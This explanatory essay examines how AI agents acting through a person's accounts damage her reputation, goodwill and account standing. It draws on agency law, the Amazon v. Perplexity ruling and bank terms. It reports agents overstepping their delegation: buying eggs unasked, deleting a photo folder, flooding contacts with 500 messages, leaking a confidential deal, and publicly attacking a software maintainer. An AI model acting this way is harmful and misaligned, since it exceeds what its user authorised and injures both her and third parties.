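# Damage to a person's reputation, relationships and account standing by AI agents acting in their name

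## What a person stands to lose when an AI agent acts for them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as sending messages, publishing posts, buying goods or booking rooms. A plain chatbot only produces text, and its user decides what to do with it. People now give agents access to their mailboxes, shop accounts and bank logins, and an agent with that access acts under the person's own name. It can finish the job and still leave its user worse off, for example with a client who has stopped answering or a seller account with new limits on it. These are losses of *standing*, which here means a person's reputation, relationships and account standing.

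### Agents and the accounts they use

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. For a software agent, the environment is mostly web pages and other programs, an action may be as small as clicking a button for the user, and "tools" are the software that makes the action possible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to change things. To count as an agent, a system had to have write access to a computer, be able to choose its tools, and do most tasks independently while still relying on "the principal" for critical decisions.

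The principal, or user, is the person an agent acts for and whose name or accounts it uses. A counterparty is any person or organization on the other side of an action, such as a friend, client, bank or platform. Agents can call on other agents, which makes "user" slightly ambiguous, but they still act in the principal's name.

A self-employed designer, for example, might let an agent use three of her accounts: the email address she uses with clients, print shops and friends; an online marketplace account where she sells posters; and an account with a large retailer where she buys paper and ink. On a typical morning, she might tell the agent to chase an unpaid invoice, answer poster buyers' questions and return a faulty printer.

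To get into a person's Gmail account, an agent asks her to approve one or more "scopes", each a short statement of what it will be able to do. Google's list ranges from reading messages to reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting everything in the mailbox, and includes "Send email on your behalf". Google advises developers to ask for the narrowest scope that will do. But the listed scopes only limit which operations the agent can perform, not whom it writes to, how often, or how rudely. Individual products can add their own checks. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer looked over the draft and clicked "Allow", and the email reached his work inbox seconds later.

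An agent can access an ordinary website through a browser, as a person would. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, describes how the agent stopped at the login page, the user took over its virtual browser and typed the password, and the agent then carried on. Cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor who has already signed in, stayed in place for later sessions. The replacement, ChatGPT Work, has had its own sign-in form since 25 August 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, OpenAI promises that the model never sees the password, but the open session remains on an OpenAI computer.

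An agent can also work inside the user's browser, on sites where she is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode for people who want to reduce the risk that an attacker will use the agent to act as them. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, announced a wallet in November 2026 that shows the user the merchant, items, total and card, and pays once she has approved with her face or fingerprint. This protects her card but does little to protect her standing with the retailer.

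With this much access, an agent can change things nobody asked it to change. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task neither required nor mentioned. When a journalist asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, it bought a dozen for about $31. The search was the task and the purchase was a side effect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, included that purchase among 695 publicly reported incidents that they sorted by type of failure. Their nearest category is "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood she had delegated. They put 261 incidents there, 91 of them involving agents that worked largely on their own. (The incidents are the ones that reached public databases, so the numbers give no rate for everyday use.)

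Boundary violations and side effects overlap but differ, because the first depend on what the user understood and the second on what the task required. If the designer knows that her agent marks every message as read, the marking doesn't violate a boundary, but it is still a side effect, and she may miss a client's question because of it. Many side effects do no harm. An agent can also damage her standing without any side effect, for example if it sends the email she asked for but writes it in a tone she would never have used.

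### Goodwill, reputation and account standing

Goodwill is a particular counterparty's readiness to answer, help, trust or overlook a fault. The designer's printer will fit in a rush job for her on a Friday because she pays on time and once redrew his price list for free. He would not do this for a stranger. She gains goodwill through dealings like these and loses it by wasting his time, breaking her word or asking for favors too often.

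The best-known account of why such readiness is valuable is the sociologist James Coleman's *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988). Coleman used "social capital" for resources that people have through their relations with others, and distinguished obligations and expectations, information channels, and social norms. Obligations matter most here. If A does something for B and trusts B to reciprocate, A acquires an expectation and B an obligation, which Coleman compared to a "credit slip" that A can call in later. The value of a person's slips depends on how many she has and on whether the people around her honour such debts; if she trusted unwisely, some may never be repaid. The slips are also not fully interchangeable between areas of life, so a printer's willingness to rush a job doesn't help a designer whose client is late in paying.

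An agent with her mailbox can call in one of these slips without any information that it exists. It asks the printer for a rush job on a poster that could have waited, he agrees, and the task log records a success. When she really needs a Friday slot a month later, she has already used up the favour. (Whether one can manage goodwill as a budget is a question of its own.)

Goodwill includes more than favours owed, as its business meaning shows. In *Trego v Hunt* (1896), the House of Lords rejected an older, narrower view that goodwill was just the likelihood of old customers returning to the old place. It described goodwill as the whole advantage of a firm's reputation and connection, perhaps the product of "years of honest work". HMRC's *Capital Gains Manual*, the British tax authority's guidance for its staff, quotes Lord Macnaghten's 1901 description of goodwill as "the attractive force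 which brings in custom".

Goodwill in the legal sense includes both a business's public reputation and its ties to particular customers. The sale of a shop doesn't require separating the two, but the distinction matters when an agent writes to one person at a time. A bad email first makes its reader less willing to deal with the person the agent acts for, and it may do no other damage.

Reputation is what people in general, including strangers, believe about a person's character and reliability. A designer, for example, gains it when clients recommend her and buyers leave good reviews, and loses it when they spread a bad story. Whether harm to one relationship also damages her reputation depends largely on whether the other person talks to others. Coleman argued that reputation cannot arise where a person's contacts have no relations with one another, since each can then only act alone to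 punish a broken obligation. He called the presence of such relations *closure*. His example was the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants handed each other bags of stones to examine in private with no formal insurance. A merchant who swapped a stone would have lost family, religious and community ties, because everybody in the trade knew everybody else.

By the same reasoning, the designer may lose one client if the agent sends a curt message to a client in another city, but several if it sends the same message to a member of the local traders' association. Public reviews have some of the same effect among buyers who will never meet.

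A good reputation is valuable because it brings future business, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) uses that fact to ask when its owner will be tempted to sacrifice it for a gain. The paper concerns AI agents that sell services under their own identities. The operator of such an agent can cheat once, keep the gain and return under a new name, and if the new name is cheap enough, reputation may fail to keep anyone honest. The designer is in nearly the opposite position, because she has only one name, which is also on her bank account and her portfolio, and she cannot discard it if her agent damages it.

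Account standing is how a platform currently treats an account: its permissions, limits, warnings and risk of suspension. The platform keeps the record, partly as risk scores that the account holder cannot see. A seller typically builds good standing by shipping on time and following the rules over a long period, and loses it through complaints, rule violations or activity that looks automated or fraudulent. Account standing can differ from the seller's reputation among buyers. A marketplace may freeze the designer's account because the agent sent forty near-identical replies in an hour, even if buyers love her posters.

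Coleman's picture of mutual favours fits this last asset badly. Social Capital Research's *Coleman on social capital*, a short overview of his theory, repeats a common criticism that he neglected power and inequality. This is a bit unfair about who holds how much social capital, since he wrote about patriarchs and senior legislators who could call in far more obligations than anyone around them. But the criticism does apply to a marketplace. The designer has dispatched orders promptly for five years, yet this gives her no obligation she can call in from the platform, which sets the terms and can revise them.

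### No balance and no backup

Losses of money and files are fairly easy to handle. The designer can check her bank balance before and after the agent's work, and she can restore a file if she has copied it. Recovery does fail in practice. Wang and colleagues record a case in which an agent asked to tidy a desktop removed a folder with some 15 years of family photographs. A second copy, which anyone can make in advance, would have fully remedied that loss.

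The designer cannot restore a client's earlier opinion of her, because it exists only in the client's mind. She can apologise, but the client will weigh the apology along with the original incident. Her account standing is stored in a database and could in principle be restored, but the platform owns the database and decides whether to restore it.

A person also cannot look up how much social capital she has. Coleman described it as less tangible than machines or even skills, because it exists in the relations among people and not in any one person. Accountants have a similar difficulty with goodwill. Under the international standard summarised by the IFRS Foundation, a firm does not recognise goodwill it has built up itself as an asset, because that goodwill is not an identifiable resource. HMRC warns that goodwill may still exist even if it is missing from a balance sheet.

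According to the same manual, when a chef or a hairdresser sells their business, the goodwill that came from personal skill does not pass to the new owner. Most of the designer's goodwill is probably of this kind, so she could not sell it or buy a replacement for it.

### What counts as damage

Damage to standing is a loss of reputation, goodwill or account standing compared with what would have happened had the agent not acted, which may differ from how things stood before. Suppose a client has already decided to drop a designer over a missed deadline, and then receives a clumsy email from her agent. He leaves with far less goodwill than he had a month ago, but he would have left without the email. Often, too, she would have written the message herself. A reminder about an unpaid invoice irritates people a little whoever sends it, so the damage is only the extra irritation caused by the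 agent's version. Any figure for the damage is an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the agent not acted.

Some safety tests for agents already treat reputational damage as a separate risk. ToolEmu is a benchmark of 144 test cases with toolkits that include Gmail, Shopify and Amazon, which is close to the designer's situation. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) lists the benchmark's nine risk categories, which include "reputational damage" alongside privacy breach, financial loss and data loss. None is specifically for strained relationships or restricted accounts, so a tester would have to file those under reputational damage or "miscellaneous".

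Harm to the recipient is the loss most easily confused with damage to the standing of the person the agent acts for. If the designer's agent sends her client's bookkeeper nine reminders overnight, he loses part of his morning. She loses standing only if he thinks less of her, which may never happen if he takes the messages for spam from a stranger. Wang and colleagues include a much nastier case, in which a coding agent's contribution to a software project was rejected because an AI had produced it. The agent then looked up the volunteer maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. This was an attack on the maintainer's reputation, and how it affected the reputation of whoever was running the agent is a separate question.

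Private data can also leak without harming a person's standing. *SafeAgent* (2025) defines privacy leakage as the improper handling of sensitive information, for instance by sharing or publishing it. The designer's agent might paste her home address into a reply to a poster buyer. She would lose only some privacy, because the buyer would think no worse of her for it. If the agent had instead pasted in another client's unreleased logo, the leak would also have infuriated that client.

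Direct financial loss is the easiest loss to distinguish from the others. If an agent orders two boxes of paper when a customer wanted one, she loses the price of a box. She gets that money back if she returns the extra box for a refund. Her account standing suffers only if the retailer counts the return against her, as it might after the tenth such mistake.

The definition does not fit well when a person knowingly accepts a loss. For example, a client demands a fifth round of free changes, and the designer tells her agent to refuse without softening it. The agent does so in two plain sentences. The client is annoyed and will be slower to do her a favour next time. She has lost goodwill she would have kept if the agent had not acted, but it seems wrong to call this damage when she knew roughly how much she would lose and judged the refusal worth it. It is better to treat the loss as real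 and *authorised*, just as paying a bill lowers a bank balance without being theft.

She authorised only what she had in mind. If the agent adds a third sentence about the client's late payments, the extra resentment this causes is damage. But an agent that never lost any goodwill would be no use to her either, because it would still be making that client's free changes.

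## Why the agent's acts are counted as the person's own

If the designer's agent adds a sentence about a client's late payments to an email, the client will blame her for it, because the email came from her. The same goes for most of what an agent does in a person's name, and a short argument explains why:

1. A counterparty sees only a name and a channel, such as an email address or a signed-in account.
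2. He holds the named person responsible for whatever comes through that channel.
3. She can rarely prove cheaply that the agent went beyond her instructions.
4. So the loss falls on her, whoever was at fault.

The conclusion is about who bears the loss first. A court might later order a software company to pay the designer damages, but it can't restore the client's goodwill toward her.

### What a counterparty sees and whom he blames

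An email that an agent sends through the designer's Gmail account arrives from her address, like the ones she types herself. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged it could not distinguish Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, from a human customer. According to a legal update in the National Law Review, an agent that signs in to a bank with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and leaves no audit trail of its own.

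A firm with a security team can sometimes spot an agent, but a client reading an email usually can't unless the style gives it away. The brokerage Charles Schwab told Bloomberg that 10 to 20 times a week it blocks agents that try to move customers' money, so it must be able to recognise some of them. Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, in September 2026, even though it complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

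But the person remains responsible even when a company detects the agent. Amazon knew that Muse was browsing for its customers and still reminded them of their contract, in a pop-up warning that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

People do sometimes blame the software. Few readers probably thought worse of the journalist whose agent bought the $31 eggs, but he had an audience to explain himself to. The designer can explain herself to one client, who may believe her and still think it careless to let a program send him messages she hadn't read. She would then still lose some goodwill, though less than if he thought she had meant the insult.

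To prove that the agent exceeded its instructions, she would have to show what she asked for, what the agent did, and that the records are genuine. Her instructions are probably in a chat history that also contains remarks about other clients. Gathering these records is worthwhile for a disputed $2,000 order, but few people would read them over one rude sentence, and asking them to might annoy them more than the sentence did. If the product asked for her approval, the records may even count against her, because they show that she clicked "Allow".

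### Actual and apparent authority

The law has dealt for centuries with people who act for others, and it is fairly settled on what happens when a human agent sends a printer an order the designer never wanted. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the agent to act that way. An agent has *apparent authority* when a third party reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

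Suppose the designer hires a human assistant, gives him access to her email account and tells him to spend no more than $500 on any print order. He orders $2,000 worth of posters. He has no actual authority to do so, but the printer has taken orders from that address for years and doesn't know about the limit. The assistant probably has apparent authority, so she would owe the printer $2,000. If she learns what happened and sells the posters anyway, she *ratifies* the order, which binds her even without apparent authority.

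This seems fair, because she picked the assistant and could supervise him, and the printer could do neither. But the printer's belief must be reasonable. If a customer who usually buys 200 posters orders 40,000 at three in the morning, the printer should probably ring her to check. The belief must also come from her own conduct, so a thief who steals her password normally has no apparent authority.

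Software does not fit this scheme well. In the Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. Under an official comment, a computer program cannot be an agent and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear what that would mean for a language model.

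The larger difference is who pays afterwards. A human assistant who ignores the $500 limit is liable to the designer for her loss. If the order doesn't bind her, he is generally liable to the printer for claiming authority he lacked. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. The designer might have a claim against the company that sold it, under her contract or product liability law, but those claims have their own conditions and defences. So if courts treat the agent as her tool, she takes on much of a principal's liability without the claim a principal would have against a disobedient assistant.

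### Contracts that nobody read

American lawmakers wrote rules for automated contracts well before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. If the designer's agent accepts a printer's automated quote overnight, she may be bound to the order before she wakes up.

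Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was her act, and the other side may show this in any manner, including by evidence that a security procedure worked. According to the drafters' comments, her electronic agent's acts count as hers. A successful login is therefore good evidence for the printer that the message was her act, though the surrounding circumstances still matter.

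Section 10, which lets people undo some mistaken transactions, probably doesn't help here. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, for example by typing 100 when she meant 10. She can avoid the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. But when the designer's own agent orders 100 reams of paper, the agent made the mistake, not the designer. Even if a court applied the section to the agent's mistake, most shops offer a chance to correct the order on a confirmation page, and the agent will have clicked through it. The designer would then have to rely on the general law of contractual mistake, which is more likely to help her if the seller had reason to know that something was wrong.

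UETA covers only transactions, so it doesn't apply to an insulting email. For statements, the best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

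The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

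The decision binds no other court, and Air Canada was a business answering its own customer on its own site, where it had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate. A self-employed designer who rents an agent from a large company has far less control over the agent than Air Canada had over its site. Still, blaming the software did not excuse Air Canada. Like Moffatt, who had a screenshot, people dealing with an agent will often have good evidence of what it told them but not know its instructions.

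### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Moffatt was a dispute between a customer and the company that ran the chatbot. Where a person uses one company's agent on another company's website, it is less obvious whose act it is. The first American appeals court to consider the question under the hacking laws decided in August 2026 that it was the user's. (Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first appeals court to address agentic AI and federal law together.)

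Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from the user's signed-in account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website, so Amazon could not easily block it. Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site.

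Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and California's equivalent law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She thought Amazon would probably show that the access was unauthorised because Amazon had not agreed to it, even though the account holders had.

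Perplexity wanted Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction proved wrong. The judge refused, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, and Perplexity appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect, so Comet's users never lost access under it.

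On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel based its decision on the word "accessed". Following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it took access to mean entering a computer system or part of one, and asked who had entered Amazon's.

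The answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, where it requests pages from Amazon and displays them. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, and the user's browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces this description to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, which the panel found consistent with both companies' accounts.

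Amazon objected that Perplexity should answer for the Assistant's actions because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions on how to navigate. The panel replied that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took that to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

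Neither precedent the two companies argued over was a close match. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court had held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, but the judges focused on whether access was authorised and largely assumed that it had occurred. *Meta v. BrandTotal* concerned a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither tool put its maker's servers in contact with the website.

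The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an AI browser. The Californian claim failed along with the federal one. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because it included the possibility that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product.

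The court could not have decided the case on the tool argument alone, because a tool can belong to either party. The deciding fact was that all the traffic went through the user's machine. Cooley expects more risk for agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay. ChatGPT's agent was built that way, with its virtual browser on OpenAI's computers, and a court could well decide that OpenAI was accessing the site. A user is unlikely to know which design she is using.

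On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal publisher FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

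At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one of the new claims, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling only allows Amazon to try to prove those claims.

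### What the ruling leaves open for users

The panel's ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. The panel only estimated, from an early record, who would win. As the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the panel did not consider whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had met the $5,000 requirement. It also expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

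The user has more reason to worry about a footnote, in which the judges wrote that their ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the case, asks whether Amazon could bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users. A hacking claim against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely to get much sympathy from judges who invoked the rule of lenity partly to protect such people. A contract claim is easier to make, because the customer agreed to the terms.

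In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit over scraping public profiles, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. But hiQ scraped as a business, whereas a retailer would struggle to show much loss from one customer who let an agent buy ink, and suing her would look terrible.

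Suspending a user's account is cheaper than a lawsuit and doesn't require a judge. Amazon "apparently" suspended some customers' accounts at first and then reversed course, according to *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. According to the article, action against users may be the more legally appropriate remedy, because a principal is liable for her agent's conduct. That rule was made for human agents, but treating the AI agent as the user's tool also makes the user responsible.

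Goldman is uneasy about both outcomes and expects no easy answer. If websites can put up contractual barriers at will, people may get into legal trouble just because they didn't check whether they were allowed to visit a site in a particular way. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and website operators need some power to exclude hostile traffic.

### The banks' new terms

Banks went further in October 2026 and began writing attribution into their contracts. The National Law Review's update covers four large institutions, three of which chose to block agents that use a customer's login:

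| Institution | Position on outside agents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logins with customers' credentials; a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does | Announced 13 October 2026; new agreement effective 1 January 2027 |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Stated 16 October 2026 |
| Citigroup | No logins or direct transactions by third-party agents | Stated 16 October 2026 |
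| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk and treats all their transactions as authorised | Terms effective 24 November 2026 |

Chase's agreement contains a ban, and if a customer ignores it, the bank will treat the agent's instructions as her own. So if she gives the agent her password and it pays the wrong supplier, the contract counts the payment as hers. Wells Fargo, in section 15 of its online access agreement, also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do and reserves the right to limit or end their access at any time. Together, these clauses make most of the argument at the start of this section unnecessary, because the customer has agreed in advance that it makes no difference whether the agent exceeds its instructions.

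The banks' security reasons are good. An agent with a password has no spending limit of its own, and signing in this way defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to show that the customer is present. Fraudsters could impersonate an agent or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions for it in a web page or message. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, spoke of "rogue agents".

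Money is another reason. The update cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warns that agents could automatically move savings out of checking accounts paying about 0.1 per cent into alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A customer with $10,000 in such an account would gain roughly $320 to $490 a year, which is a fairly strong argument for letting her use the agent.

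Supporters of user-directed agents can add that a user is only doing through software what she may already do by hand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made a version of this argument in the Perplexity case, saying that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the August opinion, thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

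Autofill is a weak comparison for banking because it cannot decide to pay somebody. But the security problem comes mostly from sharing a password, and a bank could offer agents a restricted connection instead. All three institutions that block outside agents either permit read-only data access or are developing it, and Schwab has launched its own assistant, so their stated objections may not be their only reasons for blocking.

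### Where Regulation E limits the contract

A bank cannot settle all of this by contract. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, caps a customer's losses from *unauthorised* transfers. She loses at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if she is slower. She can lose more if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which the regulation implements, forbids agreements that waive these rights.

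The protection is weaker for a consumer who gave someone else her card, code or other means of access to her account. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this rule even when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave. If courts treat an AI agent like the co-worker, or as the consumer's own tool, she bears the loss under both the regulation and the contract when the agent overpays a supplier.

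The regulation helps her mainly after she has notified the bank. After that, a clause declaring every agent transaction authorised would conflict with her right to withdraw permission. The National Law Review's update advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for example by changing the customer's credentials and resetting her registered devices.

It may also help her against outsiders. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the means of access through fraud or robbery. The outcome is less clear if a criminal tricks the agent into paying him without ever obtaining the password, because the customer gave access to the agent but not to the criminal. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying for such transactions.

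Regulation E covers accounts held primarily for personal, family or household purposes, so it may not protect the account from which the designer pays her printer. For wires and similar payments from a business account, state law generally lets a bank treat an order as the customer's if it passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. Even on a consumer account, a refund restores only the money, and Regulation E doesn't require the bank to keep her as a customer.

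## Wrong, unwanted and excessive messages sent in a person's name

An agent that never touches a bank account can still do its user considerable harm through the messages it sends. Recipients treat the messages as hers and judge her by them. A message can harm her if its content is false, it reaches the wrong person, it is one of too many, its timing or tone is bad, or it makes a promise she never agreed to. Recipients draw different conclusions from each of these faults, so the faults damage different parts of her standing.

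### False content and wrong recipients

Suppose a designer's agent tells a poster buyer that his order went out on Monday, when it is still on her desk. When he finds out, he may decide that she lied or that she doesn't check what she sends. He will probably suspect a lie if the mistake favours her, as a false dispatch date does, and carelessness if it doesn't, as when the agent describes her paper as thinner than it is. She loses some goodwill either way, but much more if he thinks she lied, and a formal complaint could also hurt her account standing.

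A false statement on a public page also threatens her reputation, because it reaches strangers. Something like this happened to Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people download and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report, he wanted to explore what it could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. It made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents flirt for their users, and started screening potential dates. The profile included a promise that he would "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

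Luo said that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". AFP quoted from the profile, so it existed, but the only evidence for his instruction and his surprise is his own account. An instruction to join other platforms arguably covers a dating site, so it is hard to say that the agent disobeyed him. He had no matches when AFP spoke to him, and there is no sign that the profile made anybody think less of him.

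The OECD's incident monitor lists "reputational" among the harms in its entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*. This is weak evidence of harm to Luo's reputation, because an AI system generated the labels and the entry also covers a second profile, which used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model, without her consent. The label may well refer to harm to Chong's reputation instead. Chong had no agent, and an academic consulted by AFP thought a human had probably linked one to a fake account with her pictures.

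A message to the wrong person can be accurate and polite and still do harm. If the designer's agent sends one client another client's quote, the recipient learns that she is careless with clients' information and may wonder who has seen his own. The client whose quote was disclosed has more reason to be angry, if he finds out.

Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho, described such a case in late 2025. According to The Hans India's *AI Agent Leaks Startup’s Confidential Deal*, a startup founder emailed him to ask whether Zoho might buy the company. The email also said that another firm was already negotiating and how much it had offered. A second email came from the startup's "browser AI agent", which apologised for disclosing confidential information and took the blame. Vembu said nobody had reviewed the apology.

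Vembu's posts are the only source for this story, and they don't make clear whether the agent wrote the first email or only the message taking the blame for it. Either way, he had reason to expect that the founder's side would pass his offer on to the next bidder. The rival firm had lost more, and it could recognise its own deal in the widely shared story even without Vembu naming the startup.

Some misdirected messages come from more ordinary faults. A user who writes for the blog Boxmining had moved his conversations with his OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp to Discord, another messaging service, and believed he had disconnected WhatsApp. While he slept, the agent tried to restore the connection, and every message his girlfriend sent him triggered an automated reply asking her to pair with the agent. She woke up to a batch of these requests. This is his own account and is unverified. The requests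 probably did little harm, since she could ask him about them, but a new client who received them would be more likely to suspect a scam.

### Too many messages, or a bad moment

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first the agent compiled a news digest and emailed it to him every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account, the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts.

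Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) made the figure of 500 famous. Those messages went to Boyd's own household, so the figure is weak evidence of harm to his standing. That harm depends on the messages sent to his other contacts. The Star's fuller account, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, doesn't give the number of other contacts, the content of the messages, anyone's reply or a technical cause.

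Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, did not dispute the incident in the remarks Bloomberg quoted. He said the tool was "simply not done yet" and was meant for technically skilled people who understand the risk. That is a reasonable response to Boyd, who patched the code himself afterwards, but not to his contacts, who had not agreed to take part.

A person who receives a flood of messages may conclude that the sender doesn't respect his time, or that something has gone wrong with her phone. The second explanation becomes more likely as the number of messages grows. Nobody believes that a designer typed 300 reminders in an hour, so her client will probably think that someone has hacked her. He could easily believe that she sent nine in a week, so nine may do more harm to his opinion of her. But 300 may lead him to mute or block her, and then he won't see the next message, which might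 be one she wrote herself and needed him to read. The messaging service may also penalize her account for the burst.

Bad timing and tone are harder to spot because every fact in the message may be right. For example, an agent might send a single, accurate invoice reminder to the right client the morning after he announces that he is closing his studio. The agent's user would have heard the news from a mutual friend and waited a week. The client concludes that she doesn't care, or that she cares only about the money. The reminder damages his goodwill toward her but usually nothing else, because bad timing is too minor to report to a platform or mention to strangers.

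That may be why well-documented cases are so scarce. A journalist can write about 500 messages or a stranger at the door, but hardly about an email that was slightly too brisk. These small faults could add up to more damage in total than the spectacular ones, though nobody has the figures to show it. (People also react to the mere discovery that an AI wrote a message, which is a separate matter from its tone.)

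### Promises the principal did not make

If an agent promises a client three more rounds of free changes without the designer's authorisation, the client is delighted, and the promise does no harm until he asks for the changes. The designer must then either do the work and lose the time, or refuse and look like someone who goes back on her word.

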